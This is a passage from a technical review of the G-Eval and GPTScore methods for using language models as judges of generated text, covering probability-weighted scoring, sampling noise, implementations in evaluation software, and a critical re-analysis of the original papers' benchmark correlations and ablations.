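This brings the score back to 2.59. Liu and colleagues describe using the probabilities "to normalize the scores", but their formula doesn't include this division. Kiln, an open-source tool for building and evaluating AI systems, does include it, so that tokens other than ratings don't lower the score, according to a comment in its code. Kiln also counts variants of a rating, such as the digit in quotation marks, as the same rating.

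(The same code describes the weights as log-probabilities, a slip that turns up in other accounts of G-Eval too. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, so they would make no sense as weights. Kiln's code converts them to probabilities first.)

Renormalizing can also hide that the model was unlikely to output a rating at all. If the ratings have only 5% of the probability, the result still looks like an ordinary score, so their total probability is worth recording next to it.

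### Estimating the probabilities from 20 samples

Liu and colleagues used two judge models. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 returned token probabilities, but GPT-4 did not at the time. For GPT-4, they generated 20 answers to each prompt and used the share of answers with each rating as an estimate of that rating's probability. If seven of the 20 answers are "2", the estimate of p(2) is 0.35. All the GPT-4 results, which are G-Eval's best known, therefore come from counting answers rather than from token probabilities.

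Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities before it picks a token at random. Liu and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0 the model would always pick the likeliest token, so all 20 samples would contain the same digit. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, a guide to a reworked version of G-Eval, gives the temperature as 2. A temperature of 2 would move summary F's expected score from 2.59 to 2.67, because flattening the probabilities pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. The effect is larger for texts with scores near the ends of the scale.

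An average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, so a scale of 1 to 5 has 81 possible average scores instead of five. Random variation between sets of answers limits the score's precision more than the 0.05 spacing does. For summary F, one set of 20 answers might contain three 1s, six 2s, nine 3s and two 4s, which average 2.50. Another might contain one 1, seven 2s, eight 3s and four 4s, which average 2.75.

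The standard error, the typical size of this random deviation, is the standard deviation of a single rating divided by the square root of the number of samples. For summary F that is 0.88/√20, or about 0.20. About 95% of the time, the estimate falls between 2.2 and 3.0. If another summary has a true score 0.20 higher and the same spread, the estimates put the two in the wrong order about a fifth of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take more than 300 samples per summary.

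The noise matters much less for averages. Over 100 summaries from one system, a standard error of 0.20 per summary becomes 0.02 for the system's average score.

Sampling also brings back ties when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the model rates one summary 5 with probability 0.97 and a second summary 5 with probability 0.99, and otherwise rates them 4. The exact scores are 4.97 and 4.99. With 20 samples each, both summaries will average exactly 5.00 about 44% of the time. This could easily happen with factual consistency on SummEval, where human raters give most systems' summaries an average above 4.8.

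### Oddities in the published prompts

The prompts in the paper's appendix seem to be adapted from instructions for human raters. The coherence prompt includes a request to "keep this document open while reviewing", which a language model can't do. It also puts the article and the summary under the heading "Example:", though they are the case to rate. The relevance prompt, which Comet's *G-Eval for LLM Evaluation* reproduces, mentions what "annotators were instructed" to penalize.

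A more serious oddity is in the prompt for engagingness, which asks how interesting a chatbot's response is on a scale of 1 to 3. The third evaluation step is to "provide a brief explanation for your rating", but the form allows scores only. The two conflict because auto-CoT has the model write the steps from the task introduction and the definition, without the form's scores-only instruction. An explanation after the number doesn't affect the calculation, but if the explanation comes first, the first token is not a rating, and the calculation needs either renormalizing or a program that finds the number later.

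The prompt for hallucinations, meaning statements the source doesn't support, lacks G-Eval's usual evaluation steps, rating scale and form. It ends with the question "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" and the word "Answer:". The formula needs numbers, and the obvious conversion is 1 for "No" and 0 for "Yes", which makes the score the probability of "No". Liu and colleagues don't specify the conversion, and reversing it would flip the sign of every correlation.

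G-Eval's QAGS tests probably used this prompt. If so, their results come from a yes-or-no question much like the ones in GPTScore's dialogue tests, and they provide little evidence about auto-CoT or rating scales.

### Software that runs under the name G-Eval

Most people who use G-Eval today probably use it through evaluation software, and the versions differ from the original and from one another. DeepEval's *G-Eval*, a page in the documentation of an open-source testing framework, puts its use at more than 10 million G-Eval metrics a day. Comet's *G-Eval* documents another version, in a tool named Opik. Kiln's is the third in this table:

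| Version | Evaluation steps | Output for each text | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | model writes them once per aspect | a rating | 1–5 or 1–3; yes or no for hallucinations |
| DeepEval | model or user writes them | a score and a reason | 0–1, from whole-number ratings |
| Opik, by Comet | model writes them and reuses them | a score and a reason | 0–1, from a whole number from 0 to 10 |
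| Kiln | the user's saved settings supply them | reasoning, then a score | 1–5, or pass, fail and critical |

DeepEval's users can write the evaluation steps themselves or supply a plain-language criterion and have the judge model write them. With only a criterion, the software generates new steps on every run, which according to DeepEval is the usual cause of inconsistent scores. It recommends starting with a criterion, inspecting the generated steps, and then keeping them the same across runs. The original method also used a fixed set of steps for each aspect.

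DeepEval's most common G-Eval metric, answer correctness, usually compares the output with an expected answer, although Liu and colleagues designed G-Eval to work without references. With an expected answer in the prompt, the judge model mostly has to compare two texts rather than rate a quality such as the coherence of a summary. We couldn't infer much about its performance on one task from good results on the other. DeepEval can also rate an AI agent's whole record of actions, including which tools it used, a task even less like those in the 2023 tests.

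The scales differ too. In DeepEval's description of the algorithm, the judge model rates from 1 to 5, but the optional rubrics, which describe what each range of scores means, run from 0 to 10. The page recommends rubrics for users whose scores cluster in the middle. So the problem of one rating dominating remains.

Opik's judge model gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. An earlier version of Comet's documentation shows an instruction to recalculate the score if the user's scale is different. Comet's tutorial uses the original coherence criterion, with its scale of 1 to 5, so the judge model presumably has to convert. It isn't obvious whether a 3 out of 5 should become a 6, by simple proportion, or a 5, by matching the midpoints of the two scales. Including 10 in the scale can also cause trouble with token probabilities, because if a model splits "10" into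 the tokens "1" and "0", the probability of "1" as the first token combines ratings of 1 and 10.

Some secondary accounts get the original method wrong. In *G-Eval Simply Explained*, a guide from the company that makes DeepEval, Vongthongsri writes that the model answers each evaluation step with yes, no or unsure. But in the published coherence prompt, the model gives a single rating after reading all the steps.

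### Reasoning before the score

Kiln's version tells the judge model to "think step by step" about each output, following the evaluation steps, before it gives a score. This is chain-of-thought in the ordinary sense, which the original G-Eval did not use. Opik has also moved away from score-only output. Its earlier documentation ended the prompt with "NO TEXT, ONLY SCORE", while Comet's *GEval*, a reference page for programmers, describes a score with a rationale. The rationale can affect the score only if the model writes it first.

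Written reasoning also changes what the token probabilities mean. Once a model has written that a summary jumps between topics and deserves a 2, it will probably give "2" a probability close to 1. The weighted score then adds almost nothing to the digit. What one would like to know is the probability of each rating over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(s) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(s | r),

where r stands for one possible piece of reasoning and p(s | r) is the probability of rating s after it. Kiln's calculation uses a single r. Suppose half of the possible reasoning leads to a near-certain 2 and the other half to a near-certain 4. The average over both is 3, but any single run gives about 2 or about 4.

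The old workaround for GPT-4 handles this better. The user samples 20 complete answers, each with its own reasoning, and averages the ratings to estimate the full average. The estimate is as noisy as before and takes much more computation, because each sample contains a paragraph or more instead of one digit.

### Judge models that hide token probabilities

Many newer judge models don't return the probabilities that G-Eval's formula needs, mainly because more of them are reasoning models, which generate reasoning before they answer. Microsoft's Azure documentation from the time of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini lists log-probabilities and temperature among the settings that reasoning models don't support.

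Support for log-probabilities is less consistent in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users quote an error message about reasoning models not supporting log-probabilities. They also found that some models returned them anyway, at least with reasoning switched off. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token but failed when asked for two or more alternatives. In a later post, a user reports that GPT-5.4 then worked with 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed.

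G-Eval depends on how many alternative tokens are available with their probabilities, because its weighted score uses the probability of every rating, not just the chosen one. Five alternatives are enough for a scale of 1 to 5 if each is a different rating, but too few for a scale of 0 to 10.

Evaluation software handles missing probabilities in different ways. Kiln stops with an error but offers a separate mode that uses only the digit. Opik requests the 20 most likely tokens, but its default judge model is gpt-5-nano, and Comet warns that newer models in the GPT-5 family may not expose log-probabilities, so scores can vary when users switch models. Without probabilities, only 11 scores are possible, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and ties return. According to earlier documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, the software applies the weighting automatically unless the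 user has a custom model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the weighting as an optional step.

Most closed models still allow sampling, though it can be inconvenient. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes how to use Claude models through OpenAI's software. This interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns only one answer per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests, each with the full article and summary. Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for temperatures below 1, but this doesn't affect G-Eval, which needs a temperature of 1 for sampling.

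Another setting, top_p, restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. Liu and colleagues set it to 1, which excludes nothing, but these Claude models accept only 0.99. For a distribution like summary F's, the probabilities of the four most likely ratings add up to 0.99, so a 5 would never appear. This loss is tiny compared with the noise from 20 samples. Reasoning is a bigger difference from the 2023 method. It is on by default in Claude 5 models, so the model reasons about the particular text before giving each sampled rating.

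## The authors' own benchmark tests

Both papers support their methods mainly with correlations between the scores and human ratings. The judge models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models have long since overtaken them, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

### G-Eval on news summaries

Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval, using sample-level Spearman and Kendall correlations. They copied this set-up from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), which introduced UniEval, the strongest earlier metric in their comparison. UniEval is a T5 language model that answers a yes-or-no question about each aspect. Its developers trained it on 30,000 artificial examples per aspect, half good and half deliberately damaged. For example, they made incoherent summaries by replacing one sentence of a reference summary with one from a similar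 summary. Liu and colleagues say that metrics of this kind learn from human ratings of summaries, but UniEval's training data contains none.

These are the Spearman correlations from the May 2023 preprint:

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
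| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 has the highest average. Its lead over UniEval comes mostly from relevance (0.121) and consistency (0.061), and the two score nearly the same on coherence and fluency. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval has a lower average than both UniEval and GPTScore.

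The four values in the GPTScore row are identical to those Fu and colleagues published for text-davinci-003 with an instruction. Liu and colleagues used the same model for the GPT-3.5 version of G-Eval, so these two rows compare the methods with the same judge model. G-Eval is ahead by 0.004 to 0.021 on three aspects and behind by 0.063 on consistency. Liu and colleagues take G-Eval's wins over GPTScore as evidence for form-filling, but with the same model the two methods hardly differ on average, and G-Eval's large improvement came with GPT-4.

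The two methods' averages aren't directly comparable, because Fu and colleagues used only 40 of SummEval's 100 articles. Other metrics that appear in both papers indicate how much this could matter. BERTScore, which uses a language model's word representations to compare a text with a reference, has a consistency correlation of 0.110 in the G-Eval paper and 0.197 in the GPTScore paper. Different software settings may explain part of that gap, which is much larger than the difference between the two methods' averages.

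The printed averages also do not match the figures for the four aspects, which average 0.523 for GPT-4, not 0.514, and 0.409 for GPT-3.5, not 0.401. The version published that December has 0.506 for GPT-4's fluency, which would raise GPT-4's average to about 0.54, but the printed average is still 0.514. None of these corrections changes the order of the methods.

### G-Eval on dialogue and factual consistency

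On Topical-Chat, the two judge models did almost equally well, with average Spearman correlations of 0.588 for GPT-4 and 0.585 for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the test set is relatively easy for G-Eval. This seems right, since much of the variation in the human ratings comes from differences between human responses and those of a weak dialogue model.

They also report a large lead over UniEval, but UniEval's own paper gives much higher figures for it:

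| Spearman correlation | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.565 | 0.605 | 0.631 | 0.551 | 0.588 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.691 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| UniEval, from the G-Eval paper | 0.330 | 0.455 | 0.430 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
| UniEval, from its own paper | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |

With UniEval's own figures, GPT-4's lead over UniEval shrinks from 0.171 to 0.011, and UniEval is ahead on coherence and groundedness. *Fusion-Eval* (2023), which uses a language model to combine several metrics, also uses the higher figures.

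The most likely explanation is that the UniEval row in the G-Eval paper has its numbers in the wrong columns. The columns are for Pearson and Spearman, but the caption lists Spearman and Kendall. For each aspect, UniEval's second number is about three-quarters of its first, which is a typical ratio of Kendall to Spearman. If so, UniEval's average Spearman correlation in that test was 0.552.

It's also unclear how Liu and colleagues grouped the responses. They calculated correlations "for each turn of the dialogue", which could mean at the sample level or the dataset level, and the choice can change the correlations a lot.

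The QAGS results, which concern factual consistency, separate the judge models much more clearly:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail, Pearson | CNN/DailyMail, Spearman | XSum, Pearson | XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| UniEval | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.159 |

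On the CNN/DailyMail half, where summaries mostly copy from the article, GPT-4 is no better than the older metrics, and BARTScore has the highest Pearson correlation. GPT-4's advantage comes from XSum, where the summaries rephrase more.

GPT-3.5's Pearson correlation on XSum is 0.211, about half its Spearman correlation of 0.406. A skewed set of scores could cause this. For example, if the model scored most summaries above 0.95 but a few accurate ones near 0, those few errors would affect Pearson's r much more than Spearman's ρ, which uses only ranks. Anyone who quotes a single number for this test should say which coefficient it is, because GPT-3.5 would seem nearly useless as a judge if only the Pearson figure were given, and mediocre if only the Spearman figure were.

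### GPTScore on summaries and translations

To save money on OpenAI's API, Fu and colleagues randomly selected 40 samples from each summarization dataset and 100 from each dialogue and data-to-text dataset. They computed dataset-level correlations for dialogue and sample-level correlations for everything else.

Here are some of the Spearman correlations for SummEval. The GPTScore rows are for prompts with an instruction.

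| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore, average of 19 judge models | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.322 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-001 | 0.401 | 0.475 | 0.410 | 0.343 |
| GPTScore, text-davinci-003 | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 |
| GPTScore, Flan-T5-XL | 0.470 | 0.436 | 0.421 | 0.344 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on news and paraphrases | 0.425 | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.339 |

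A larger judge model wasn't reliably better. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, did better on coherence and fluency than either of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. Whether GPTScore improved on the fine-tuned BARTScore also depended on the model. Flan-T5-XL did better than BARTScore on all four aspects, but the average GPTScore model did worse on every aspect except consistency.

The correlations are much higher on NEWSROOM, a set of news summaries from seven systems. With an instruction, they range from 0.60 to 0.74 across the 19 judge models and four aspects. The column labels in the detailed results don't match those in the paper's own chart, so it's safer not to quote figures for single aspects. BARTScore without fine-tuning reached 0.63 to 0.70 on the same data, and the GPTScore averages are only 0.006 to 0.014 higher, so the high numbers are probably due mostly to the test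 set.

When the prompt includes an instruction, the correlations for factuality on the XSum half of QAGS are only 0.09 to 0.29, and average 0.20. One would expect this weakness from a method based on the probability of the text. The test is also hard because one system generated all the summaries, so a metric can't do well just by giving low scores to a poor system's output.

It is unclear how many summaries these factuality results are based on. Each article in this set has only one summary, so 40 samples would mean 40 summaries, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to differ significantly from zero. None of the 19 models reached that. However, the figures for two older metrics, 0.054 for MoverScore and 0.184 for a BARTScore variant, match the full-set figures in the G-Eval paper, so Fu and colleagues may have used all 239 summaries or copied the older metrics' results. With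 239 summaries, a correlation of 0.20 would be clearly above zero, though still weak.

GPTScore did worse than ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, on REALSumm, where human raters counted how much of a reference summary's content each summary covered. ROUGE-1 scored 0.464, and the best of the 19 GPTScore models scored 0.451. This makes sense because ROUGE compares the summary with the reference, while GPTScore's standard summarization prompt contains only the article.

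GPTScore also did poorly on translation fluency. On Chinese-to-English translations, the 19 models had an average correlation of 0.102 without an instruction, 0.111 with one, and 0.160 with both an instruction and demonstrations. For accuracy, the average with an instruction was higher, at 0.278, but still below the fine-tuned BARTScore's 0.310. In data-to-text, adding demonstrations helped in some cases and hurt in others. For text-davinci-001, they raised the fluency correlation from 0.271 to 0.479 on one restaurant dataset and lowered it from 0.397 to 0.271 on another.

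### The FED dialogue results

The most surprising results are from the FED dataset, where GPTScore uses the yes-or-no prompts. Fu and colleagues compared five GPT-3 models with three versions of BARTScore and two dialogue metrics. One dialogue metric, Mehri and Eskenazi's, is also named FED and uses the dialogue model DialoGPT to compute how probable certain replies are, such as "Wow! Very interesting." or a complaint that the chatbot is boring. The other, from *DynaEval* (2021), is a model trained to tell real conversations from versions with replaced or shuffled turns.

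These are the Spearman correlations for whole conversations. "CNN" stands for fine-tuning on news summaries and "Para" for fine-tuning on paraphrases. The last five columns show GPTScore with different GPT-3 models.

| Aspect | BARTScore | + CNN | + CNN + Para | FED | DynaEval | ada-001 | babbage-001 | curie-001 | davinci-001 | davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.017 | −0.149 | −0.189 | 0.257 | 0.437 | 0.187 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.569 | 0.134 |
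| Error recovery | 0.094 | −0.122 | −0.137 | 0.120 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.457 | 0.094 |
| Consistency | 0.026 | −0.067 | −0.102 | 0.116 | 0.367 | 0.337 | 0.099 | 0.184 | 0.329 | 0.181 |
| Diversity | 0.133 | −0.025 | −0.139 | 0.137 | 0.378 | 0.149 | 0.052 | 0.215 | 0.628 | −0.066 |
| Topic depth | 0.082 | −0.066 | −0.176 | 0.109 | 0.498 | 0.090 | 0.129 | 0.282 | 0.669 | 0.341 |
| Likeability | 0.099 | −0.063 | −0.118 | 0.374 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 0.220 | 0.321 | 0.634 | 0.184 |
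| Understanding | −0.115 | −0.176 | −0.182 | −0.003 | 0.365 | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.524 | 0.196 |
| Flexibility | 0.093 | −0.102 | −0.103 | 0.249 | 0.383 | 0.327 | 0.449 | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.072 |
| Informativeness | 0.092 | −0.075 | −0.105 | 0.429 | 0.426 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.188 | 0.602 | 0.317 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.062 | −0.006 | −0.148 | 0.247 | 0.410 | 0.442 | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.503 | −0.101 |
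| Average | 0.058 | −0.085 | −0.140 | 0.204 | 0.398 | 0.253 | 0.213 | 0.286 | 0.543 | 0.135 |

The model text-davinci-001 has the highest average in the table, 0.543. The newer text-davinci-003 has the same number of parameters but averages 0.135, the lowest of the GPT-3 models, and its values for diversity and inquisitiveness are negative. The two fine-tuned BARTScore versions have negative values for all ten aspects, while plain BARTScore has a negative value only for understanding.

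For single responses, the two davinci models are much closer, averaging 0.383 and 0.328. The paper's text swaps the two differences, giving 0.408 for single responses and 0.055 for whole conversations, but its tables show the larger gap for whole conversations. The 2023 preprint has the same mistake.

Fu and colleagues could not explain the gap and wrote that they would need OpenAI to disclose more about the model and its training. In the preprint, they pointed to tuning on human feedback and called for research into when such tuning fails. But text-davinci-003 isn't a worse judge in general, since on SummEval it averages 0.417 with an instruction, compared with 0.407 for text-davinci-001.

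The answer format might be part of the problem. The prompt labels its two options (a) and (b), but the answer at the end is "Yes." without the letter. If text-davinci-003 tended to start its answer with "(a)", the probability of "Yes" would partly measure how likely the model was to leave out the letter. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts for single responses end the same way and worked much better.

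The negative values need some care. In a sample of 100 conversations, a correlation of −0.066 could easily arise by chance. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval:

1. Convert the correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which gives −0.066 again, because z and r are nearly equal for small values.
2. The standard error of z is 1/√(100 − 3), or 0.102.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.265 to 0.133.
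4. Converting back to correlations gives −0.26 to 0.13.

The interval for inquisitiveness is −0.29 to 0.10. Both intervals should be slightly wider for Spearman than for Pearson correlations. So text-davinci-003's scores may have had no association with the human ratings for these aspects, or even a weak positive one. We can conclude that the scores were of little use, but not that the model tended to give worse conversations higher scores. The gap between the models is still real, because the interval for text-davinci-001 on diversity is 0.49 to 0.73.

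No single negative value in the table is statistically significant; significance would require a value of about −0.20. BARTScore's ten negative values in a row are weaker evidence than they appear because they aren't independent. All ten come from the same conversations, and people who like a conversation tend to rate it highly on several aspects.

The column for the FED metric also looks wrong. Its correlation for topic depth is 0.109 here, but Mehri and Eskenazi reported 0.470 to 0.522 across four versions of DialoGPT. For diversity it is 0.137, against their 0.414 to 0.449. They used all 124 conversations, but leaving out 24 is unlikely to make such a difference. DynaEval's figures are much closer to those in its own paper, where the same ten aspects average 0.379. Fu and colleagues describe ada-001, which has 350 million parameters, as comparable to both dialogue metrics. That is roughly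 true of the FED metric, but DynaEval is well ahead at 0.398.

Even text-davinci-001's impressive results may reflect a shortcut. A judge model could get a good correlation on FED's conversations just by recognizing which ones were between two people, because their quality differs a lot from that of conversations with the two chatbots, Mitsuku and Meena. On a scale of 1 to 3, topic depth averaged 1.80 for Mitsuku, 2.28 for Meena and 2.78 for humans. Topic depth has the largest gap between humans and Mitsuku, and it is also where text-davinci-001 did best. For single responses, the three sources had similar ratings, with Meena slightly ahead of the humans, and the model's correlations were lower.

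### Small samples and old systems

Each SummEval article has 16 summaries, so if the true correlation is 0.4, the correlation measured on one article has a standard error of roughly 0.23. Averaging over 40 articles reduces the standard error to about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.07. With all 100 articles, the interval would be about ±0.05. When two methods score the same summaries, researchers can estimate the difference between their correlations more precisely than this, but they have to test it directly.

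Liu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests for G-Eval. Fu and colleagues mark significant results, but only for comparisons between prompts with and without instructions or demonstrations, not between GPTScore and other metrics. They still write that three Flan-T5 models "significantly outperform" the fine-tuned BARTScore on all four SummEval aspects, although the smallest margin is 0.004.

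Some of the marks for significant improvement are hard to believe. One is for an increase from 0.427 to 0.428 on SummEval, and another is for a drop from 0.377 to 0.371. The marks are therefore weak evidence even for the comparisons they cover.

This uncertainty was a known problem before either method existed. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) found wide confidence intervals for summarization metrics' correlations with human ratings, and many metrics showed no statistically significant improvement over ROUGE. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals for correlations between systems' average scores, which narrowed when more human ratings were collected.

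The tests are much stronger evidence for large differences, such as the one between GPT-4 and ROUGE on SummEval, than for small ones. Without controlled comparisons, they also can't separate the effect of the scoring method from the effects of the model and prompt. Later attempts to reproduce G-Eval's figures have not always succeeded.

All the human-rated texts in these correlation tests come from systems from 2020 or earlier. Many of those systems made errors that newer ones rarely make, and a metric that detects such errors may be less useful for choosing between two good summaries. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found a similar problem with ROUGE in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. When they compared only pairs of systems with small differences in their automatic scores, as is common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation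 with human judgments was close to zero.

The original GPTScore and G-Eval papers didn't directly test how well their scores rank systems, because their SummEval results compare different summaries of the same article. *Fusion-Eval* had to calculate system-level correlations for UniEval and G-Eval from their released scores, since the original papers hadn't reported them.

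## Controlled comparisons and attempts at reproduction

An ablation removes or changes one component of a method and keeps the rest the same, so it can separate the effects of the judge model, the prompt and the scoring formula. Both original papers include ablations, and later researchers have run more.

### Instructions and demonstrations in GPTScore

Fu and colleagues scored SummEval summaries with and without an instruction that names the aspect. These are the Spearman correlations, averaged over the 19 judge models:

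| Aspect | No instruction | Instruction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 | 0.022 |
| Consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 | 0.010 |
| Fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 | 0.014 |
| Relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.009 |

Without an instruction, GPTScore gives each summary a single score, which has a correlation of 0.31 to 0.40 with each of the four sets of human ratings on SummEval. Naming the aspect raises these correlations very little. So most of GPTScore's agreement with people on this dataset comes from the summary's probability given the article, whichever aspect the user asks about.

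The instruction's effect varies by model. For coherence, it raised GPT-2 XL's correlation from 0.353 to 0.399 and Flan-T5-XL's from 0.428 to 0.470, but it slightly lowered text-davinci-003's correlations on three of the four aspects. The paper also lacks a useful control, an instruction that names the wrong aspect. If a prompt asking for a "fluent" summary predicted coherence ratings as well as one asking for a "coherent" summary, the gain would come from having any instruction.

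Demonstrations had larger effects, in both directions. The next table gives average Spearman correlations for two data-to-text sets about restaurants, BAGEL and SFRES:

| Dataset and aspect | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, informativeness | 0.391 | 0.406 | 0.403 |
| BAGEL, naturalness | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.332 |
| BAGEL, fluency | 0.358 | 0.376 | 0.416 |
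| SFRES, informativeness | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| SFRES, naturalness | 0.291 | 0.317 | 0.342 |
| SFRES, fluency | 0.236 | 0.268 | 0.282 |

The paper describes these results inconsistently. It reports in one passage that demonstrations improve on instructions alone, and in another that they do "much worse" on average. The averages support the first claim for naturalness and fluency, but informativeness fell slightly on both datasets.

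The effect of demonstrations also varied a lot around these averages. When the results are split by the four model families, demonstrations lowered the correlation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and six of those 10 concern informativeness. For the GPT-3 models, demonstrations raised the fluency correlation from 0.329 to 0.434 on BAGEL but lowered it from 0.309 to 0.261 on SFRES.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to the choice of examples. That seems plausible, and it might also explain why informativeness benefited least. A few good sentences can show a model what natural writing about restaurants looks like, but not which facts the next description should include.

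In translation, correlations with human accuracy ratings barely improved beyond four examples, and the smaller models sometimes did worse with one example than with none.

### Merging the definitions of several aspects

The largest gain from changing a GPTScore prompt came from adding other qualities to the one being scored. Fu and colleagues used text-curie-001, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, to score how interesting single chatbot responses were in the FED data. With the question "Is this response interesting to the conversation?", the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.308 with human ratings of interest. The correlation rose to 0.486 when they asked instead for "an interesting response that is specific and engaging", and to 0.514 when they combined definitions of interest, engagement, specificity, correctness and relevance. Adding three more definitions did not improve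 it further.

GPTScore presents merging definitions as a way for a small model to beat a large one, since the small model got 0.514 with merged definitions and text-davinci-001 got 0.501 with the definition of "interest" alone. But with 100 responses, a 95% interval around 0.514 runs from about 0.35 to 0.65, so the two models are effectively level. The comparison also favors the small model, because only it got merged definitions. The researchers used the human ratings to decide the order in which to add aspects, then picked the best of eight prompts on the same data, which someone starting on a new aspect without ratings couldn't do.

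The increase from 0.308 to 0.486 is large enough to take more seriously, but it doesn't show that the merged prompt measures interest better. People who find a response interesting probably also find it engaging and relevant, so a score for general quality can predict their interest ratings quite well.

A partial correlation can separate the two possibilities. It measures how well a score predicts one rating among texts with the same value on another. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings of both interest and engagement, and the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The partial correlation between the score and interest, holding engagement fixed, is

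(0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.19.

Such a score would help find good responses. But a user who asks for a score on one aspect might reasonably expect it to identify responses that are engaging but not interesting, and it would be nearly useless for that.

### G-Eval without its probabilities or its steps

Liu and colleagues ran two ablations of G-Eval with GPT-4 on SummEval. One used the rating directly instead of the probability-weighted score, and the other left the auto-CoT evaluation steps out of the prompt. These are the Spearman correlations:

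| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |
| Without probabilities | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.438 | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Without auto-CoT | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.403 | 0.538 | 0.500 |

The probabilities add about 0.020 to the average over the four aspects, and auto-CoT adds about 0.023. The printed averages give gains of only 0.012 and 0.014 because the full version's average is wrong. Its four aspects average 0.523, while the other two printed averages are correct. The corrected gains are still small, and the paper has no significance tests for them. More than half of auto-CoT's gain comes from fluency, where the published numbers have other problems.

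The probabilities mattered more for GPT-3.5, whose printed average fell from 0.401 to 0.346 without them. The two tests differ slightly, because only the GPT-3.5 version used real token probabilities. GPT-3.5 may also have given the same digit to more of the summaries, which would give the weighting more ties to break.

Kendall's τ moved the other way. GPT-4's average τ was 0.418 with probabilities and 0.446 without them, and it was higher without them on all four aspects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. Here is how that could happen. Take 100 pairs of summaries with no ties in the human ratings, and suppose whole-number ratings put 40 pairs in the right order and 10 in the wrong order, with 50 tied. Then

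τ-b = (40 − 10) / √(50 × 100) = 0.42.

Now suppose the weighted scores break all 50 ties, 29 correctly and 21 incorrectly. That gives 69 concordant pairs and 31 discordant ones, so τ-b is 0.38. The weighted scores contain extra information, since they order the tied pairs better than chance, but τ-b still goes down. They would need to order at least 32 of the 50 correctly to raise τ-b.

This explanation requires a version of τ that shrinks the denominator when there are ties, as τ-b does. With τ-a, the same change would raise the value from 0.30 to 0.38. So the higher τ suggests that the weighting broke many ties in the wrong order, but it isn't good evidence against the weighting.

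### Auto-CoT with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee repeated the auto-CoT test with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613), averaging 20 answers for each text. They also varied the form of the answer. The table shows dataset-level Pearson correlations on SummEval:

| Evaluation steps | Answer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | score only | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
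| None | score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| None | free answer to a question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| None | rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
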